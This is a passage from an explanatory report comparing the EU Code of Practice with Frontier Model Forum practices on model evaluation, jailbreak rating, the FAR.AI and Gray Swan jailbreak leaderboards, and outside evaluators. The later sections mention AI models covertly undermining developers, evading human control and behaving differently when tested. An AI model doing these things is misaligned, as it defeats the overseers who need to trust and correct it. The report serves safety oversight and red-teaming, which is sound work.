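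*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that the leading companies weren't thorough either. It checked three developers' model reports from that spring against STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. It found many details reported inconsistently and said the industry particularly needs to document elicitation conditions better.

### Baselines and sample sizes

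A test score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Members of the Frontier Model Forum commonly use the performance of human experts, or of people who do the same task without the model. The Forum leaves the details to each company, including how much time the comparison group gets, whether it may use the internet and whether the company pays participants for doing well.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that professional watchmakers repair 19 of 20 watches, beginners with the model repair 9, and beginners with a search engine repair 3. The Forum mentions that developers may treat a bottleneck as still in place if novices with the model perform well below expert level. By that standard, 9 repairs against 19 is reassuring, but beginners with the model still repaired three times as many watches as those with a search engine. The expert baseline is safe only if the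 danger starts near expert level, an assumption the Forum states openly. A company that uses this baseline should explain why performance well below expert level would be harmless.

The baseline can also vary by language. Beginners who search in Estonian may find much less than those who search in English, so the same model could give them more uplift. The Forum's multilingual brief lists language-specific baselines as future work, so companies can't yet get them from a shared source.

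Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate for the test setting, but doesn't prescribe a baseline. The Code's glossary suggests showing internal validity through large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power, which is the probability that a trial will detect a real effect. If a model raises the true success rate from 15% to 35%, a trial with 20 people in each group will find a statistically significant difference about three times in ten. The company would need a little over 70 people in each group to find one eight times in ten. The Forum recommends "sufficient sample sizes" for threat simulations without giving a number, and calls this an early candidate practice.

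The next requirement, external validity, is how well a result carries over outside the test. A trial can exaggerate the danger because the organisers give everyone a clear goal, a workbench and the right materials. It can also understate the danger if the harmless substitute task is harder than the real one or if participants give up sooner than a determined attacker would. The company should document such differences. Reproducibility, the last requirement in Appendix 3.1, means other people can repeat the test and get consistent results. A company can support this by securely giving the AI Office its test data, code and elicitation methods.

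### What 30 failures in a row can prove

Companies often want to conclude from a test that a model lacks a capability. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution about negative results, since they may come from a poor experiment or too few trials. When there are few trials, a model that has the capability can still fail all of them by chance.

Suppose that testers give a model 30 independent trials at repairing a watch with a robot arm, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, they set this probability to 5%:

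(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The model could therefore have a true success rate of about 9.5%. At that rate, a batch of 30 trials would still produce no successes one time in 20, and an attacker making ten independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

More trials lower the limit, but slowly.

| Trials, all failed | Highest true success rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
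|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

After 30 failures in 30 trials, the company can report that the model's success rate is probably below 9.5% with these tools, prompts and time limits, but it can't honestly report that the model "cannot repair watches". That result leaves plenty of room for a safety margin if the tier starts at a 40% success rate, but 30 trials are far too few if even one success in 50 attempts would be unacceptable. A positive result is easier to interpret, because a single genuine success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes.

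The 9.5% figure also accounts only for chance. If the robot arm was badly calibrated, the model would have failed 300 trials just as it failed 30, and the longer series would only have made the company more confident in a wrong answer. The trials must also be independent. Thirty attempts at the same watch provide little evidence about other watches, and the formula does not apply if the model learns from each failure. Before counting failures, testers should read some of the attempts to see why the model failed.

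A company that wants to show that a capability is absent therefore needs more than repeated failures at the same task. It could show that the model also fails at much easier parts of the task, such as telling two screws apart, even with good tools and many attempts. That would be stronger evidence than another 30 failures at the whole repair. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report similarly recommends basing decisions on several tests and other evidence, because one test is unlikely to be conclusive. Like the Forum's biosafety brief, it does not make clear which combination is enough, so each company has to judge for itself.

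### Staff, resources and time

Most frontier developers keep the people who assess a model separate from those who build it, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Developers may also choose to separate the assessors from whoever makes the final decision. Appendix 3.4 requires neither separation. Some developers also write down their methods and scoring rules before a test, which makes it harder to change the criteria afterwards. The Forum doesn't recommend this in every case, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only once it is under way.

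The Code sets stricter requirements for qualifications than the Forum, which values specialists highly but treats hiring outside ones as optional. Under the Code, a testing team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, indicated by a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised test for the risk, or three years' work in the field. The team must also have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, engineers who can find bugs and refusals that lower the scores, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. External evaluators must have adequate resources too.

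A company that follows the Forum's practices is most likely to fall short of the Code on testing time. The Forum reports that relative assessments take days, and that bottleneck assessments of models near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if testers find something worrying. Appendix 3.4 of the Code gives at least 20 business days (four working weeks) as appropriate for most risks and methods.

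The two periods cover slightly different work. The Forum counts from the day the testers receive the model, whereas the Code's period includes designing, adapting and debugging the tests. A team that spent two weeks preparing before it received the model might meet both. The Code gives 20 days as an example, not a fixed minimum, so a company could justify less time for a test it had already run on several similar models. It should record its reasons, and a release deadline would not be a good one.

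Threat simulations take so much work that the Forum suggests running them periodically to measure the general level of risk, rather than for every model. A signatory can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, but an uplift trial on last year's model provides little evidence about a stronger model released this year. The signatory would need either a new trial or other evidence that the new model gives no more uplift than the old one.

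The Forum also describes developers who put precautionary safeguards in place and finish their detailed assessments during a limited release. This practice is risky for a signatory, because the Code requires the full assessment before the company places the model on the market. A small release to paying customers in the EU could count as placing it on the market, even if the company calls it a preview.

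## Testing safeguards and rating jailbreaks

The company whose model helped 14 of 20 beginners repair a watch might still be able to release the model. Suppose the company repeats the trial with refusal training and account monitoring in place, and only 4 beginners succeed, one more than with a search engine. The model is as capable as before, but the product adds much less risk, provided the beginners tried as hard to get around the safeguards as real users would.

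A regulator needs both results, because the 14 without safeguards shows how much depends on them and the 4 with safeguards shows how well they held up. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore argues that companies must report test results from before and after they add safeguards.

### Five kinds of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* describes the safeguards that its members use or are researching. It came out on 30 June 2025, just before the final Code.

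| Kind | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Filters dangerous material out of the training data, or tries to make a trained model forget it | Users can put the missing knowledge back through a prompt or fine-tuning |
| Behavioural alignment | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave well when it works alone | Nobody knows how reliably the training holds |
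| Detection and intervention | Scans requests, answers or the model's internal activity, and blocks what looks dangerous | Stricter filters block more harmless requests |
| Access control | Verifies users, releases the model in stages, and limits which systems it can reach | Identity checks cost users privacy and convenience |
| Supporting ecosystem | Gives outsiders information and tools, for instance for screening DNA orders | The developer doesn't control these defences |

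Developers rely more on the safeguards they add around a finished model than on experimental methods such as making the model forget certain abilities. The Forum warns that a modest amount of fine-tuning may restore those abilities.

In cybersecurity, filters that block attackers also block some defenders, because both ask for many of the same things. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. It deliberately blocks a large share of the low-risk requests as a safety margin, so some honest security staff get refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that measures whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones. Without the second measurement, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

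### How to test whether safeguards work

Companies usually combine several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose refusal training and a filter each stop 90% of harmful requests when tested separately. If the two fail independently, only 1% of requests get past both. But if the same rewording defeats both, as many as 10% could get through. Separate tests can't distinguish these cases, which is why the Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards together as well as one at a time. Separate tests still make it easier to find and repair the weak part.

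The Forum lists several ways to run the combined test, including internal teams, specialist firms, selected researchers and rewards for people who report flaws. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, such as higher usage limits or even the model's weights, so that the risk estimate errs on the side of caution. Some have also begun to model the remaining risk by combining data on how much effort it takes to defeat a safeguard with experts' estimates of how many attackers there are and how long they would keep trying.

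Under Commitment 5 of the Code, signatories must have appropriate safeguards throughout the model's life that are sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. Which safeguards are appropriate depends partly on how the company releases the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, so a company that publishes the weights can't count those filters as protection.

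Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company's release decision depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply it must test that safeguard. The company must use at least state-of-the-art methods and consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether people have bypassed it or could, and whether it is likely to become less effective. The watch company's decision depends almost entirely on its safeguards, because they cut the successes from 14 to 4. It therefore needs far more testing than a company whose unprotected model helped only 4 beginners.

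The Forum's report rates "partly met" here, by the standard used for Measure 8.1. It covers the same questions and notes that safeguards can weaken as attackers find new methods. But it describes most of the tests as things developers "may" do, and its chapter on testing doesn't link the amount of testing to how much the company relies on a safeguard. It also gives a signatory little help with manipulation, as does the Forum's work on thresholds.

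### The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework

Safeguard tests often find many successful jailbreaks, from those that may produce an answer of no practical use to those that may give an attacker a working tool. The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to use its Jailbreak Rating Framework to rate jailbreaks in a common way and fix the worst first. The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks. Ferreira compared it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws.

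The framework combines scores in four categories into a tier. Anthropic had published a draft scale with four very similar categories that summer, and its explanations are a useful guide to what each one means:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. Help that speeds up experts scores higher than help that is useful only to novices.
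- **Capability scope:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same jailbreak works on.
- **Ease of deployment:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Ease of discovery:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the jailbreak. One that is already public gets the full score.

In Anthropic's draft, assessors add the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak "informational".

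The last category depends partly on whether the person who finds a jailbreak can keep it secret. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix the ones they know about.

### One invented jailbreak, scored three times

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a model write working attacks on one common type of flaw in web-shop software. The example below adds the category scores together, as in Anthropic's draft, but the 0–4 range for each category and the tier boundaries are invented. A total of 1–4 points is low, 5–8 medium, 9–12 high and 13–16 critical. The scores and boundaries for rating real jailbreaks are in the Forum's framework document.

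The assessor gives 2 points for capability gain, because the model saves a skilled attacker some time but public tools already do much of the work. Scope gets 1, because the jailbreak works on many shops but only one type of flaw. Deployment gets 3, because the attacks need only small corrections to run. Discovery gets 1, because a specialist needed three weeks to find the technique and has told only the developer.

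| Category | First report | Somebody posts it online | A free tool can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | Not scored |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 3 | Not scored |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 4 | Not scored |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Tier | Medium | High | Informational |

A jailbreak's severity can change even when the model's behavior doesn't, so a company that rates a jailbreak only once may soon be relying on an outdated rating. Anthropic gave the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would reveal nothing new.

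Adding scores can also understate a rare but terrible case. A jailbreak that uncovers a single devastating flaw might score 4 for capability gain, 0 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery, for a total of 5, which would make it "medium". To address this, Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise the calculated level but never lower it. The Forum's announcement doesn't mention a similar rule.

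### Would two assessors agree?

Another assessor could also reasonably conclude from the first report that the model gives experts substantial help (3 points instead of 2) and that the flaw has two distinct variants (2 instead of 1). The total would then be 9, and the jailbreak would move from medium to high even though nothing had changed.

The Frontier Model Forum hasn't yet established how often this would happen. It plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether those ratings reflect real differences in risk. Until it has done those tests, a company shouldn't treat the tier as a measurement. Agreement between assessors seems the most useful issue to raise in comments, which are due by 21 December 2026.

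In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had two people independently label a fifth of a sample of 600 model answers as jailbroken or not. Their agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good, but the labellers belonged to one team and had only two options. Assessors will probably find it harder to agree on several tiers, especially if one of them works for the company that has to fix the problem.

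### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues did that work for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. In June and July 2026, they tested the safeguards of several companies' models with the same method. They collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500. The team used 360 harmful requests, split evenly between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They first screened the attacks on small samples of these requests, then used the full set only for those that passed.

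An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
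| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at only $24. The leaderboard's figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's own tools and don't include the cost of carrying out an attack.

The difference between the two pairs of models is too large to be noise, but the zeros do not rule out successful attacks. By the formula used earlier for repeated failures, 1,000 random attacks without a success are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

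The automatic graders make this worse because they tended to miss successful jailbreaks. They wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in the human-checked sample, and 33% in biology. At that last rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, too low to count. The graders probably miss borderline answers most often, and the team did record ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3, so an attack can score high enough. Still, FAR.AI's counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

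The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which can be the most effective kind against well-defended models. It covered only chat, so it didn't measure what an agent with tools might do. The UK AI Security Institute's experience suggests that determined attackers would do better. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the institute's testers had jailbroken every system they tried, although the time some models withstood attack had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

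FAR.AI published a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. A developer meets it if no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get the model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is deliberately low, and Timm and colleagues say that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. They say a model that fails it lacks state-of-the-art protection, because several rivals already use publicly described defences that would have stopped the jailbreaks.

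That argument could matter under the Code, because Appendix 3.3 calls for state-of-the-art testing of safeguards, and Google and xAI, whose models did badly, have both signed the safety chapter. FAR.AI's standard has no legal status, but the AI Office could reasonably ask either company whether its own tests had found these jailbreaks and, if so, why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

### Gray Swan's tracker

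The AI security company Gray Swan launched a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It has results for 54 models on chemical safeguards and 54 on biological ones, from single messages and longer conversations. It reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Gray Swan gathers attacks through public competitions with cash prizes, and it keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

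| Model | Chemical safeguards: broken per attempt | Biological safeguards: broken per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker who tries many times can have a good chance of succeeding even if each attempt rarely works. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 77% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards at least once, and a 96% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company that monitors accounts might block the attacker after the tenth. The published rates don't show how much such monitoring would help.

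Private questions make it harder for a developer to train for the test, but also for outsiders to check the results. A company that disputes its score can't simply rerun the benchmark.

FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, which work repeatedly, while Gray Swan measures how often an attempt succeeds, so a model could have no universal jailbreaks and still fail on 3% of attempts. The tables also don't cover the same models, because Gray Swan's newest reports concern versions released after FAR.AI's tests. Google's models did worse than OpenAI's in both projects, and that agreement is harder to dismiss than either result alone.

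### From a severity tier to an acceptable risk

A severity tier describes one known jailbreak, so it isn't enough for a signatory to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That risk also depends on unreported jailbreaks, how many people would use them, and whether other safeguards would stop the harm. Ease of discovery covers only a small part of the probability that signatories estimate under the Code. Software security has a separate score, EPSS, for the likelihood that attackers will exploit a flaw. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* includes EPSS among the systems that people who rate jailbreaks can learn from, and the Forum could usefully add a similar score.

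The baseline for capability gain is also a problem. In Anthropic's draft, assessors compare the jailbroken model with what is already publicly available, so the gain could fall to zero if a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. This comparison is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but using it as a reason to accept the risk has the same problem as a marginal-risk clause.

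Ratings are more useful for triggering action. A company could commit in its framework to reconsider its acceptance decision whenever somebody reports a jailbreak rated high, and to restrict the model if it can't fix the problem by a set date. It would need another scale for biological and chemical jailbreaks, which the Forum's framework doesn't cover.

Suppose the watch company receives such a report after release, gives the jailbreak to 20 new beginners, and repeats the trial with every safeguard on. If 12 of them repair a watch, the company can no longer rely on the earlier result of 4, and it must fix the jailbreak or restrict the model. If only 5 succeed because the monitoring team closes most of the accounts on the first morning, the company may have grounds to keep selling the model while it works on a fix, even though the jailbreak's rating is the same in both cases.

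## Bringing in evaluators from outside the company

Appendix 3.5 of the Code usually requires a signatory to have independent outsiders evaluate its model, even though its own staff could run every test described so far. The Forum's members also use outside evaluators, but their shared practice lets each company decide when it needs them.

### What the Forum means by a third-party assessment

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside evaluators can confirm a company's own work, check its safety claims by different methods (which the Forum calls "robustness"), or provide expertise its staff lack. Using different methods helps because each can miss problems that another might catch.

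| Purpose | What the outsiders do | Watch-repair version | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Rerun the company's tests | Repeat the weekend trial with new beginners | They need almost the same model and full documentation |
| Confirmation | Review the test design | Ask whether the chosen watches are typical | They can't see mistakes made while the test was running |
| Confirmation | Review the reasoning from results to release | Ask whether 4 successes out of 20 justify a release | They see safeguards on paper, not in use |
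| Robustness | Run tests of their own design | Try pocket watches, which the company never considered | Quality varies between evaluators |
| Robustness | Attack the safeguards | Try to get repair advice past the filter | Even experts can miss an attack |
| Supplementation | Add expertise to the company's own tests | A master watchmaker writes the exam | They help with the company's tests and don't usually check its claims |

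Outside evaluators usually rerun only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety, or close to a threshold. This can uncover a programming error, a biased scoring rule, or a model whose score depends on tiny changes in the prompt.

A small replication can also mislead. Suppose the watch company counted 4 successes among 20 beginners with its safeguards on, and an outside team repeated the trial and counted 8 among 20. Even if the safeguards worked equally well both times, chance would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The outside team would need to test more beginners before it could confirm or reject the company's figure.

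The Forum considers outside assessments particularly valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, when a company is using a new kind of safeguard, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For models far from a threshold, it thinks checking selected parts of the company's work may be enough. It warns that few organisations can do outside assessments rigorously and securely.

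The Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need while protecting training data and model weights. Assessors should first show that they can keep sensitive material safe. A version of the model with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" for tests that outsiders design.

### When the Code lets a company skip outside evaluation

By contrast, Appendix 3.5, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2025), requires a signatory to have qualified outsiders evaluate each model unless it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or has made a reasonable search and found nobody suitable.

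The exception for a "similarly safe or safer" model uses the comparison in Appendix 2.2, which sets limits on benchmark scores and on new features that could add danger. The reference model must have gone through the Code's full risk process or have been on the market before the Code came out. A watch company that releases a cheaper assistant with lower scores on every relevant benchmark could probably skip the outside evaluation. If the cheaper assistant can also order spare parts, the company would probably need the evaluation.

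The exception applies separately to each risk. A model that is no better than its predecessor at biology but much better at hacking still needs outside evaluators for cyber offence.

Its main weakness is that the company makes the comparison itself. If poor elicitation keeps the model's scores low, the company might wrongly conclude that the model is similarly safe, and so skip the outside evaluation that could have exposed the mistake.

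The other exception applies only if the company has made a real effort to find an evaluator and found none. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Forum has warned that evaluators are scarce, so a small developer, or one that needs an unusual speciality, could plausibly claim this exception. A large company would find it harder to argue that nobody could test its model's hacking ability.

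The grades below use the standard from the comparison for Measure 8.1.

| Element of Appendix 3.5 | Closest text in the Forum's report | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk | Third-party assessments "where appropriate" | Partly met | A company could decide that they are never appropriate |
| Evaluators are external and independent | Assessors exercise independent judgement | Partly met | For some tests, a sufficiently separate internal team counts |
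| Evaluators test the model itself | Hands-on tests or document reviews | Partly met | A document review alone would do |
| Evaluators have relevant expertise and protect confidential information | Domain expertise and security readiness | Met | The Forum's principles cover both |
| Evaluators get adequate access | The minimum information necessary | Partly met | The version with the fewest safeguards is optional |
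| Evaluators get adequate time and resources | Reviews work best with sufficient time | Partly met | The report gives no period or budget |
| If nobody suitable is available, the company allows for the added uncertainty | None | Absent | A company could proceed as if nothing were missing |

The Forum published its report 25 days after the final Code but excluded "regulatory compliance assessments" from its scope. A company can cite the report on how to design an outside evaluation, but not as a reason for going without one.

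### Who counts as qualified and independent

Under Appendix 3.5, evaluators need expertise in the risk, skill in testing models, and suitable security and confidentiality arrangements. Their independence is harder to judge. An evaluator with no shares in the developer might still hope for another contract or share an office with its staff.

The AI Office has treated the standards for outside evaluators under the Code as an open question. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, provisionally set for 15 July, on how independent evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have. The AI Office wanted the experts' opinions to help it develop requirements, but the call set none. Where no official requirement exists, a signatory should record why it considers an evaluator independent and note any facts that suggest otherwise.

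The workshop didn't cover the Scientific Panel or the experts whom the Commission can appoint to evaluate a model. A company therefore can't assume that an evaluator who is acceptable for its own evaluations is also acceptable for the Commission's, or vice versa.

### Setting the terms of an engagement

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. Embedded evaluators work inside a company, with access to its staff and systems. The letter also recommends AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. Several signatories lead organisations that would do the evaluating, so they were partly describing the terms they want for themselves. One of them is Jacob Steinhardt, chief executive of the non-profit research lab Transluce.

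The company normally chooses its evaluator, so an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a neutral body assign auditors instead. It argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That is overstated, because FAR.AI and Gray Swan have published results that companies didn't control. But testers without a company's help usually can't see its unreleased models or internal records.

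In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum accepts payment that doesn't depend on the findings and asks for funding that would continue even after an unfavorable report. Transluce goes further and takes no payment for its current work at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. It must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

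**Conflicts of interest.** The letter's signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

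More money could ease the staffing problem, but it wouldn't give METR any power over Anthropic. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A signatory that relies on METR should disclose the social ties to the AI Office along with METR's findings, although the ties don't show that the findings are wrong.

Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still using it internally. Testing the final version also shows little about whether the company's monitoring works, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Apollo Research, which specialises in studying models that covertly work against their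 developers, adds that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments.

**Publication and redaction.** The letter would let a company redact a report only temporarily and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators to protect confidential information but gives them no right to publish. Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, covers outsiders who test a model after release. It protects them from retaliation for publishing their findings if they meet certain conditions.

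An evaluator can also review a developer's redactions. In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR the full version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) then assessed what kinds of material Anthropic had removed from the public version and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons.

### What outside evaluation has achieved

A good evaluation report has little effect on safety if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and co-authors, examines 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 to find out how often companies respond. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the team found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

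That leaves 25 findings, or about one in seven, with a documented response such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because companies sometimes repair a problem without announcing it or crediting the person who found it, but a regulator can't count undocumented repairs. The sample also includes work by academics and government institutes, so it doesn't measure how companies treat evaluators they have hired. Governments did little better. The team found some policy response to 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

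Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those in food, drugs and finance. A signatory could adopt some of these procedures without waiting for a law, by assigning a responsible person and a deadline to every significant outside finding and then asking the evaluator to check the repair.

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a more detailed example. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

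The outside evaluators agreed that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company that quoted only their agreement would therefore mislead a regulator. The argument that a model poses little risk because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable.

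Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments.

METR had much deeper access for two reports on AI that speeds up AI research, published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't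 discuss.

METR saw far more in November than in October, but its readers had access to less of the information it had relied on. Deeper access can make an evaluator's judgement better informed but also harder for others to check.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving ongoing, employee-like access to embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. Both companies have since linked their arrangements to a White House accord on outside evaluation.

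Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

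A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining human control, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

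| Term | Appendix 3.5, with Appendix 3.4 | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Each systemic risk, unless an exception applies | Misalignment and automated AI research, in METR's recent reviews | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Access | As appropriate, model internals, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Varies; Transluce gets a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests |
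| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Selection | The signatory appoints qualified, independent evaluators | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the assessors and approves Transluce's staff |
| Publication | No right to publish | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce publishes, but not its results on internal-only models |
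| Redaction | Evaluators protect confidential information | Anthropic can require redactions, and METR can disclose them | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can say whether they mattered |

OpenAI's pilot and METR's reviews of Anthropic both allow enough time by the Code's standard, and both let outsiders see training and monitoring, which an ordinary test of a finished model wouldn't. But neither is broad enough for a signatory, because neither amounts to an outside evaluation of weapons, cyber and large-scale manipulation risks. SecureBio's expertise could help Anthropic with biology, and OpenAI also uses other outside testers, but both companies would need to match their evaluators to each of the Code's risks.

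Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so their work can't have informed that release. It could help with a later model.

Goodfire's role fits Appendix 3.5 least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which resembles what the Forum calls supplementation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the role to contract work. It also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the conflicts file still needs a careful entry for an evaluator that the developer has tried to buy.

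### Why companies limit access, and what critics answer

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It presents embedded evaluators as a way to let outsiders examine such material and publish reasoned conclusions. It said its November redactions protected information that could speed up other AI developers. That is partly a safety argument, since faster rivals could add to the risk, but withholding the information also benefits Anthropic commercially.

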